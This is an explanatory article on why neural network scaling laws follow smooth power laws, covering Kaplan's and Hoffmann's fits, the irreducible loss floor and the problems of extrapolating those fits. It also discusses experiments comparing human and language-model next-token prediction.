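# Why neural network scaling laws are smooth and have not levelled off below human level

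## What a scaling law says and why its regularity was unexpected

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a trained neural network's error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. The best-known examples are for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the standard design for such models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Error fell by the same percentage each time they multiplied the scale by the same factor. The relation with computation held across eight orders of magnitude, and they saw no deviation at the upper end.

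This is useful because a laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate what a much larger model will achieve. It is also odd, and Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They called the dependence on model size and computation "especially mysterious".

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averaged 4.3 characters in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. By convention, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of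 arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6 × N × D, and doubling both N and D quadruples C.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens of text the model has not seen. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size that Kaplan's team used, would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options. It is *e* raised to the loss in nats, so it is 2 for the first model and 50,257 for the second.

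Confusing bits with nats causes mistakes. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of that year, had halved the loss of its predecessor GPT-2, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, while the GPT-3 figure comes from a formula that gives loss in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.3, so the reduction is about a quarter rather than a half.

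### The power law and its floor

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and N or D can take the place of C. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches at infinite scale. The remainder is the reducible loss, and it follows a power law: multiplying C by a fixed factor always multiplies it by another fixed factor. The exponent α sets how fast it falls, and A sets how high the curve lies.

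Kaplan's team found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. At 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about a million times the computation.

Taking logarithms shows why these plots are straight. If the constant L∞ is zero, log L = log A − α log C, a line with slope −α. Otherwise, only log(L − L∞) gives a straight line, and a plot of the total loss bends. The table follows a hypothetical model with a loss of 3.0 nats, 1.5 of them irreducible, and an exponent of 0.05.

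| Computation, relative to the start | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Slope of total loss on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 2.84 | −0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 2.56 | −0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.017 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.38 | 1.88 | −0.010 |

The curve bends so gradually that over a few orders of magnitude an observer could easily mistake it for a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no constant, so their exponent applies to the whole loss. Their formula therefore reaches zero at infinite scale, which would mean predicting every token perfectly. They wrote that the trends must eventually level off, since text has some real unpredictability. They also found that their own laws conflict at around a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, where the law for computation predicted a lower loss than the law for data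 allowed. They guessed that this crossing might mark the true unpredictability of language, though the scale at which it would occur was uncertain by an order of magnitude in either direction.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added the constant when they extended the work to images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted L∞ as an estimate of the entropy of the data, the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The reducible loss then estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution exactly. For language, they could not meaningfully estimate L∞, even using results from the largest GPT-3 models.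 Further training can still be useful as the loss approaches L∞, since their image models kept getting better at classifying images after their loss on generating images had begun to flatten.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Why do models of different sizes fall on one smooth curve, with little scatter? Why is that curve close to a power law rather than an exponential or some other function? And why has it not levelled off while the models are still worse than people?

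Smoothness and power-law scaling are separate properties. An exponential decline is smooth but isn't a power law. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fits results from a wide range of tasks and architectures, including cases where the slope changes partway, using smooth curves made of straight stretches on log-log axes joined by rounded bends. A power law can also describe the overall trend of a curve that isn't smooth. Suppose a network improved only in jumps, each of which needed ten times the computation of the last and removed 11% of the remaining reducible loss. Over many jumps, the reducible loss would follow a power law with exponent 0.05, even though it would stay flat between them.

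A clean power law can approach a floor at any height, so smooth scaling doesn't rule out a plateau below human level. If a network could use only the five most recent tokens, more parameters and data would improve it smoothly, perhaps along a perfect power law, toward the best prediction that five tokens allow. It would level off there, well behind a reader who remembers how the paragraph began. The fitted L∞ would then include a limit of the network as well as the unpredictability of the text, which is why the assumption behind Henighan's reading matters so much. Even without a plateau, a small exponent can put human level out of practical reach.

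"Human level" only has a clear meaning for a specific task. Even GPT-2 appears to beat people at guessing the next token, as Branwen remarked in a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), but it was far behind them at almost everything people use language for.

### Why a plateau seemed likely

A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and then a small general-purpose network processes each position separately. Nothing in the design corresponds to grammar, objects or causes. Branwen lists further handicaps: these models lack the brain's feedback loops, stop learning once training ends, and generally cannot think longer about a hard case. GPT-3 needed orders of magnitude more data than a child. It had somewhat over 100 billion parameters, while a very loose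 estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion. One might expect the curve for such a crude design to break often or level off far below human performance.

Branwen uses this expectation to argue that the brain may have no secret advantage in its architecture, since the curves do not behave as expected and extrapolating them to human performance does not generally require quadrillions of parameters. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a worse design could have a higher curve or a shallower slope without a break.

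A more specific reason to expect trouble was that the interesting parts of language contribute very little to the loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* follows a model that predicts text one character at a time. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces brings this down to about 5, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and from there each further tenth of a bit is harder to remove. If the model must choose between "he" and "she" for a woman named Janelle in a 73-character sentence, choosing at random instead of correctly adds one bit to the loss, or 0.014 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Almost everything that looks like understanding therefore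 lies in the last small fraction of the loss, which a learner with limited capacity might never reach.

Branwen granted that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have to know much of what a person knows, but the argument had always struck him as something like a magic trick. Theorists had already described universal learning algorithms that worked in theory but needed computers larger than the universe. He had several reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. Models might have to grow by absurd factors (he wrote of 100 orders of magnitude) because the scaling curves "didn't cooperate". The architecture might be unfit for abstraction and saturate at a poor level. Or the training measure might keep improving while the network learned only more facts and surface patterns, and nothing deeper.

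Of these doubts, only the one about an unfit architecture predicts a plateau in the strict sense. If progress required absurdly large increases in scale, the exponent would be tiny, but the loss would still fall. A shortage of text would stop scaling before the law had been tested. A network that only accumulated facts could have a loss curve that followed the law perfectly and still have disappointing abilities. None of the doubts is about smoothness, which hardly anyone seems to have thought of predicting.

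Branwen had shared some of these doubts. Before GPT-3, he thought the results of several large models, including T5, Meena and Turing-NLG, showed the curves starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, with 117 times the parameters of GPT-2, and it stayed on the trend. The earlier evidence for a bend was weak. Those models came from different laboratories and differed in training data and design, so their scores never formed a single curve.

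Some of the earlier pessimism also had a practical source. Making a network bigger is easy to try, but *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post that draws mostly on practitioners' experience, explains why that alone did not work. The training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and the computing infrastructure all have to work at once. If the correcting signals fade or explode on their way through a deep network, or the optimiser stalls, extra size does not help. Smooth scaling appeared only after engineers had solved these problems. Published curves therefore come from carefully tuned runs, and the tuning accounts for some of their smoothness.

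### Amodei's answer

In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why scaling works. Amodei, who had been one of Kaplan's co-authors and by then ran one of the leading AI companies, answered that nobody knew and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact".

Amodei offered a tentative explanation, which he described as hand-waving. In many physical systems, a few strong correlations account for much of the behavior and a long tail of weaker ones accounts for the rest. Language might be similar. A model would first learn that there are parts of speech and that nouns follow verbs, then increasingly subtle regularities, with each tenfold increase in scale capturing more of the tail. This would help explain the missing plateau, since with enough rare patterns a bigger model always has something left to learn. To produce a power law, though, the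 value of the patterns would also have to decline in a particular way along the tail, and the model would have to learn them in roughly that order. Amodei still considered the smoothness unexplained. He compared parameters to a bucket and data to water, which makes it plausible that the two should grow together but doesn't explain why the loss falls so evenly.

Patel also asked Amodei what he would blame if scaling stopped short of human intelligence. Amodei named shortages of data or computation, and then the architecture. If those were ruled out, he would suspect the loss itself. For example, the tokens that matter most for expert programming may be so rare that they barely affect an average over all tokens. This is close to Branwen's worry about a network that perfects the surface of language, and we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether that worry is justified.

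Theorists were still trying to explain scaling laws in 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the predictability of the loss as a strong hint that a simple explanation exists and "remains to be found". *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as open questions which properties of the data, the task or the architecture produce power laws, and under what conditions the laws fail. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the puzzle as why the loss follows a power law over so many orders of magnitude and what sets the exponents. A complete answer to that puzzle would still not establish where the floor of the loss lies relative to human performance.

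## Loss measured across model families

### Training data in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied language modelling, machine translation, image classification and speech recognition, and measured how error falls as the training set grows. In each field they took a leading design and cut its training set into portions, each roughly twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the network size that did best on held-out data. The project used about 50 years of GPU time. In every field, the error followed a power law over a long stretch of the range.

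Most theoretical work predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but most of the measured exponents were smaller, between 0.07 and 0.35. Models that predict the next word had the lowest, about 0.066, so doubling the training text reduced the loss by only 4.4%. In speech recognition the exponent was 0.30, and doubling the recordings reduced errors by 19%.

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has so little data that it can only guess. Their image classifiers did no better than chance until they had about 25 images of each class. In the second, error falls as a power law in the amount of data. In the third, error should level off at an irreducible value, but they reached this region only in toy problems.

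A network of fixed size levels off as its training data grows. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. The long straight line appears only when the network grows along with the data, because the line joins the best results of many networks that each level off. A plateau in a single network is therefore ordinary, but the lack of one in the line across networks needs explaining.

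Changing the design mostly moved the line up or down. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had nearly the same exponent for word prediction, and replacing one optimiser with another lowered the loss of character models by about 5% without changing the slope much. (Kaplan's later comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, complicates this.)

On the largest training sets, many networks had errors above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. They recommended that other researchers use such departures to find faults. Tuning cannot make a network's error look lower than it is, so the points that ended up on the line are real. But a researcher who stops tuning once a point reaches the line won't learn whether more tuning would have moved it below.

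### Parameters, computation and other kinds of data

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters, on datasets ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.076, when data was plentiful. For large models with limited data, the exponent for the number of tokens was 0.095, compared with 0.05 for computation. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the text by about 6% and doubling the computation by a little over 3%.

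Some of the regularity depends on choices about what to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With these included, networks of different depths no longer fell on a single line. The paper also excluded one-layer networks from the fit for computation, because the curve has a visible lump where two-layer networks take over. The fit was poor for the smallest dataset. These exceptions don't undermine the result for larger models, but the line doesn't extend to the smallest scales.

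The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. This partly explains the low scatter. If the loss depended strongly on shape, a slightly wrong choice at each model size would add its own error, and the points would spread out.

To study other kinds of data, Henighan and colleagues shrank photographs to tiny sizes and turned each one into a sequence of colour values, so that nearly the same kind of transformer used for text could predict the values one at a time. The table gives some of the exponents from all three projects.

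| Work | Task | What grows | Exponent | Fitted floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, error rate | Data | 0.128 | none fitted |
| Hestness and colleagues | Next word, loss | Data | 0.066 | none fitted |
| Hestness and colleagues | Image classification, error rate | Data | 0.309 | none fitted |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Next token, loss | Computation | 0.050 | none fitted |
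| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 8 × 8 pixels, loss | Computation | 0.19 | 3.13 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Images of 32 × 32 pixels, loss | Computation | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Video, loss | Computation | 0.14 | 0.95 |

An exponent fitted with a floor describes only the reducible loss, so the lower rows cannot be compared directly with the upper ones.

The images of 8 × 8 pixels are valuable because the models came close to the floor. It lies at about 600 nats per image, and a model with around a billion parameters was only a few nats above it. The reducible loss still followed a power law there. Larger images are harder. By the fitted laws, getting within one nat of the floor takes about 1,900 petaflop-days for an 8 × 8 image and 2.7 × 10^26 for a 32 × 32 image. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.)

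A smooth average can conceal examples that improve in jumps. To check, Henighan and colleagues measured the loss on each of a thousand randomly chosen test images across their series of models. For essentially every image, the loss followed a smooth power law plus a constant. They also looked briefly at individual text passages and found the same pattern. So the smoothness does not come only from averaging over images, but it could still come from averaging within an image, since a 32 × 32-pixel image requires 3,072 separate predictions.

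### Two laws that could not both hold

Kaplan's laws for computation and for data conflict because of how he proposed to use additional computation. Based on his fits, each tenfold increase in computation (C) would go toward a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text, so the amount of text (D) would grow roughly as C^0.26. Under the law for data, the loss falls as D^(−0.095), so the loss of a model that reads each text once and is limited by how much it has read can fall only as C^(−0.025). But the law for computation had the loss falling as C^(−0.050), twice as fast, so the two lines had to cross.

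The lines met at about 10,000 petaflop-days, with the wide margin of error already described. Henighan and colleagues then found the same conflict in images, so it was not specific to text. They also noticed that the learning curves of larger models came closer to the limit set by the data, and suggested that the compute curve would eventually bend to join that limit. Changing the exponent for the best model size by only 5% moved the crossing point a long way, so it was a poor basis for estimates.

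### How Hoffmann changed the picture

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated how best to divide computation between model size and training tokens in three ways: from the lowest points of the training curves, from sets of models that all used the same computation, and from a formula for the loss. In all three estimates, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of computation. With ten times the computation, the model and the training text should therefore each be about three times larger.

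They blamed the disagreement with Kaplan mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually lowers it gradually, and much of the improvement comes near the end. Kaplan used a schedule of the same length for every model and read off losses partway through, where they are higher than they would be at the end of a shorter schedule. His models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* supports another explanation, which is compatible with the first. In its experiments with two-layer transformers, the disagreement depends on whether the embedding parameters count towards model size. These make up a large share of a small network and a small share of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the growth rate.

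Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same computation as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of texts. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data might have included more of the test material.

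Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant is the irreducible loss. The next term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by limited training on limited text. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so these two terms are 0.083 and 0.163 nats and the total loss is 1.94 nats.

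| Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

Multiplying both model size and training text by ten takes a hundred times the computation. This lowers the total loss by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81 nats, but about halves the reducible loss, from 0.25 to 0.12. The last row shows that if the model grows without limit and no text is added, the loss levels off at 1.85, which is still higher than the larger run's 1.81.

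Kaplan's contradiction largely disappears if the amount of training text grows as C^0.5. His law for data then has the loss falling as C^(−0.048), almost exactly the rate in his law for computation, so the two lines are nearly parallel. Hoffmann's formula cannot produce such a conflict because it includes the limit set by the data as a term. Chinchilla's training used about 6,800 petaflop-days, close to where Kaplan's laws were supposed to collide. The predicted collision was due more to his recommended mix of parameters and text than to any property of language.

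It is probably a coincidence that Kaplan's laws crossed at 1.7 nats and Hoffmann's constant is 1.69. The two teams used different texts and tokenized them differently, and a change of tokenization alone changes the loss per token.

The same kind of formula works for some models that do not process text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in or correcting a corrupted version. Parameters and tokens should again grow at similar rates, but the best mix uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann's and a correspondingly smaller model.

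### Forecasts of runs not yet finished

A curve fitted to finished experiments can always be adjusted to suit them, so a forecast made in advance is a stronger test. The best-known forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. It reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

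This is good evidence against a bend somewhere in those four orders of magnitude, at least for that code. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training computation or its data, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast or place GPT-4 on a public curve. It had also spent a large part of the project on making training behave predictably at every scale, because a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error. The forecast therefore shows how well a recipe chosen for its steady scaling keeps to its curve. An arbitrary recipe might not do so. (OpenAI also forecast some scores on programming tasks, which are a different matter.)

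*On the origin of neural scaling laws* lists Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used scaling laws when deciding how to divide computation between parameters and text. Choosing a model's size this way tests the predicted loss only if the developer also publishes the forecast and the result.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) re-examines the original runs behind Hoffmann's formula. The formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but it does worse when fitted only to the runs that used less computation and then used to predict those that used more. Its errors increase with the gap in computation.

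*Skaling* (2026), which proposes a compromise between Kaplan's formula and Hoffmann's, shows that a good fit reveals little about how well a formula extrapolates. On a collection of training runs called Farseer, Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the loss and the new formula for 99.8%. But Hoffmann's error is about three times the new formula's when predicting bigger models, and more than twice as large when predicting longer training. On the most distant runs, the two are almost equally accurate. When both are fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of the runs, however, Hoffmann's error on distant runs is about six times the new formula's.

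These are errors in the formula, and a loss curve can be perfectly smooth even when the formula for it is slightly wrong. They do weaken the claim that the curve is exactly a power law in both parameters and data.

### How much the fits determine

Hoffmann's third method, the fitted formula, disagreed with the first two even within its own range. The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth of model size with computation, and the formula gave 0.46. The formula's reported uncertainty range was only 0.454 to 0.455, which would rule out the other two estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and could not reproduce that fit. Their own fit of the same kind of formula agreed with the first two methods.

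Near the best mix of parameters and tokens, the loss curve is so flat that two fits can predict almost the same loss but give ideal model sizes that differ by nearly a factor of two. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's computation, Hoffmann's formula gives an ideal size of 40 billion parameters, while his method of comparing models with equal computation gives 73 billion on another dataset, C4. The paper's own refit for C4 gives 70 billion. Yet Hoffmann's formula predicts losses only 0.006 nats apart for 40 and 70 billion parameters when the tokens are adjusted to keep the computation equal. That is less than the shift of about 0.02 that Kaplan estimated comes from changing the random numbers at the start of training.

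This flatness also explains why the advice remained sound despite the faulty fit. If the exponents for parameters and data are α and β, the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the training computation. With Hoffmann's printed values, it rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the advice robust and takes the near-equality of α and β as the main empirical lesson, since it keeps the ratio almost constant.

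*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether loss follows a power law by comparing power-law fits with exponential fits, both with a constant that the loss levels off to. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when only the amount of data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when only model size varied. Power laws fit the losses of its models of random walks on graphs nearly as well as those of its language models. The comparison is a weak test, though, because an exponential completes nearly all its fall within about one order of magnitude of data or model size. The power law's better fit shows that loss declines slowly and over many scales, but many other functions could match that.

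The same work recommends abandoning the two-variable formula. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D fitted the measurements better, including those held back from the fit. Such a network is useful for estimating the loss between measured points, but there is no reason to trust it far outside their range, and it has no exponent for a theory to explain.

The constant matters more than any of these refinements. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving it out can more than halve the exponent, and the effect is larger for Hoffmann's formula. With the best mix of parameters and tokens, his formula gives a loss of 3.09 nats at 6 × 10^18 operations and 2.23 nats at 3 × 10^21, the ends of the range over which he compared models with equal computation. Between these points, the reducible loss, which is the loss above the constant, falls with an exponent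 of about 0.15. A power law with no constant through the same two points has an exponent of 0.053. That is almost Kaplan's 0.050, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two teams comes from whether they included a constant.

The next table extends that straight line to larger scales and compares it with Hoffmann's formula and a hypothetical curve with a loss floor of 1.50. All three agree at the ends of the measured range.

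| Computation (operations) | Floor at 1.69 (Hoffmann) | Floor at 1.50 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.56 | 2.58 | 2.63 |
| 3 × 10^21 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 5.8 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 1.93 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| unlimited | 1.69 | 1.50 | 0 |

Careful measurements could distinguish the curve with no floor from Hoffmann's, because it is 0.07 nats too high in the middle of the range. The curve with a floor of 1.50 never differs from Hoffmann's by more than about 0.02 nats within the range, which is as much as changing the random seed can shift the loss. Averaging many runs would remove the randomness, but not the effect of slightly worse tuning at one end of the range, which could produce the same difference. This curve and Hoffmann's both fit well, but their floors, the lowest loss that scale can reach, differ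 by 0.19 nats. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models describe the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies it to scaling laws.

There is also some evidence of curvature, which none of these columns includes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest-, middle- and highest-compute thirds of their best runs and found different slopes, so projections from very small models were inaccurate. They left this curvature out of their formula and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

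Henighan and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems, which allow a rare check on what a fitted floor measures because each question has a definite answer and the true floor is therefore zero. On problems harder than those in training, the fitted floors were still 0.14 nats per token as computation grew and 0.28 as parameters grew. These floors must come from the models, the training or the fit. The same check is impossible on ordinary text because nobody knows its true floor.

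The irreducible loss, or floor, can be no higher than the loss an actual model achieves. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the best result on recent text is 0.334 nats per byte, by the openly available model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The floor fitted to that text is 0.317. If that floor is right, scaling cannot remove about 95% of the model's loss. If the true floor is lower, more of the loss is reducible, so the paper's estimates of how much can be recovered depend on the assumed floor.

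## How people do at the prediction task the models are trained on

To place human level on the loss curve, we need to measure people's loss. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, but a reader can only name a few likely words. Since 1951 researchers have therefore estimated human loss from people's guesses, bets and comparisons between pairs of tokens.

### Guessing and betting on letters

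Claude Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the loss in bits per letter of an ideal predictor. He used people in place of the ideal predictor. Each subject saw a stretch of text and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses.

The counts reveal how a subject ranked the letters but not how confident the subject was. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. Perhaps every letter had the same 80:10:10 odds, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter. Or perhaps 70% of the letters were certain and the other 30% were three-way ties, which gives only 0.48 bits. Shannon's bounds are these two extremes. If q₁ is the share of letters found on the first guess, q₂ the share found on the second, and so on, they are

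upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

lower bound = Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports that the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when people had 100 letters of preceding text.

These figures are bounds on the entropy of English, not measurements of a person's own loss. To score 0.6, a person would have to know exactly when the next letter was certain and when several letters were equally likely. Someone equally confident in every first guess would score 1.3. The lower bound also assumes that people rank letters as well as an ideal predictor would, so the true entropy could be lower.

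In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next symbol in a text. Subjects divided their money among the 26 letters and the space, and a bet on the correct symbol paid 27 times the stake. A subject who put a share *b* of the money on the correct symbol therefore multiplied it by 27*b*. The loss is log₂ 27, about 4.75 bits, minus the average base-2 logarithm of that growth factor. Cover and King's estimates of 1.25 to 1.35 bits correspond to money growing about elevenfold with each symbol. The shares serve as probabilities, so this loss is the same measure as a model's and penalizes overconfidence in the same way.

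For a long time, people predicted text much better than machines did. *The predictability of letters in written english* (Schürmann and Grassberger, 2007) gives estimates of about 1 to 1.5 bits per character for people and 2 to 2.4 for the best algorithms. These numbers are all imprecise. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) notes that estimates of the entropy range from 1 to 2 bits and that the texts used were probably not representative of English.

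Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After 100 characters of web text, the models' loss was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had interpreted his results as levelling off at around 100 letters, but the models' loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, though for poetry it seemed to level off. A model's average loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the text, so with long contexts English must be more predictable than it looked to subjects who saw 100 letters. As one of the models trained, its loss after short contexts settled early, while its loss after long contexts improved much more slowly.

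### People and models on the same text

Unlike the work above, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on the same passages, in two experiments that used web pages from the OpenWebText collection.

The first experiment measured top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the predictor's top guess is right. The 60 participants were either staff or advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. On a website, they read a passage, guessed the next token, saw the answer and went on to the following token. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an openly available model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every participant.

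Part of this gap arose because players had not studied how the models divide words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change came from removing this unfair difficulty, because the filter also drops many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate much better than people do.

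The second experiment estimated perplexity, which depends on the whole set of probabilities. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, but ratios are enough. If a person considers one alternative half as likely as the true token and another a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible, the person must give the true token a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. In general,

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

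where h(y) is the person's probability for the true token y, and r(x, y) is how likely the person considers token x relative to y. Since most alternatives contribute almost nothing to the sum, the experimenters let GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, propose likely ones and then corrected for its preferences.

Fifty-four people each saw the opening of a web page, at most 120 tokens long, and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2-small. They judged how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. Pooling their answers meant assuming that everyone has the same probabilities, which is questionable. People did worse than GPT-2-small by this measure too.

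Sampling only a few alternatives makes this estimate of human loss too low, by up to half a bit in tests on models. But some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating exact probabilities, which makes the estimate too high. The accuracy experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on stated probabilities.

### Practice and the unnatural task

One objection is that the volunteers were beginners, whereas Go programs were called "superhuman" after beating professionals who had trained for years. Nobody trains for years at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the rest. They accept that some people might overtake GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that anyone could beat much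 larger models.

Five hours is little practice, so the ranking of people against the smallest models is uncertain. Their ranking below GPT-3 is less uncertain, because a player would have to nearly double the average score to match it, and the most practised players showed no sign of approaching that.

Another objection is that the game tests the wrong ability. People predict quickly as they read, without naming their predictions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that language models' predictions can forecast reading times, eye movements and brain activity, which suggests that the brain does something similar. A deliberate guess on a website may capture only part of what the brain knows. The brain's unstated predictions could therefore be better than any of these games indicate, and no experiment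 here can rule that out.

Shlegeris and colleagues argue that writing and predicting are different tasks, in reply to some people who doubt the result because humans write much better than GPT-2. Predicting requires weighing all the plausible continuations, whereas a writer needs only one sensible one. It also helps a predictor to notice details that don't affect whether a text makes sense, such as how often a website misspells a name.

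### Where the human estimates fall on the curve

In 2020 it was reasonable to think that models were still far behind people. *The Scaling Hypothesis* assumed that people reach about 0.7 bits per character and that models still had to improve by more than 0.4 bits. In a footnote, Branwen guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. By extrapolating GPT-3's curve, he calculated that matching people would take 2.2 million times as much computation as GPT-3.

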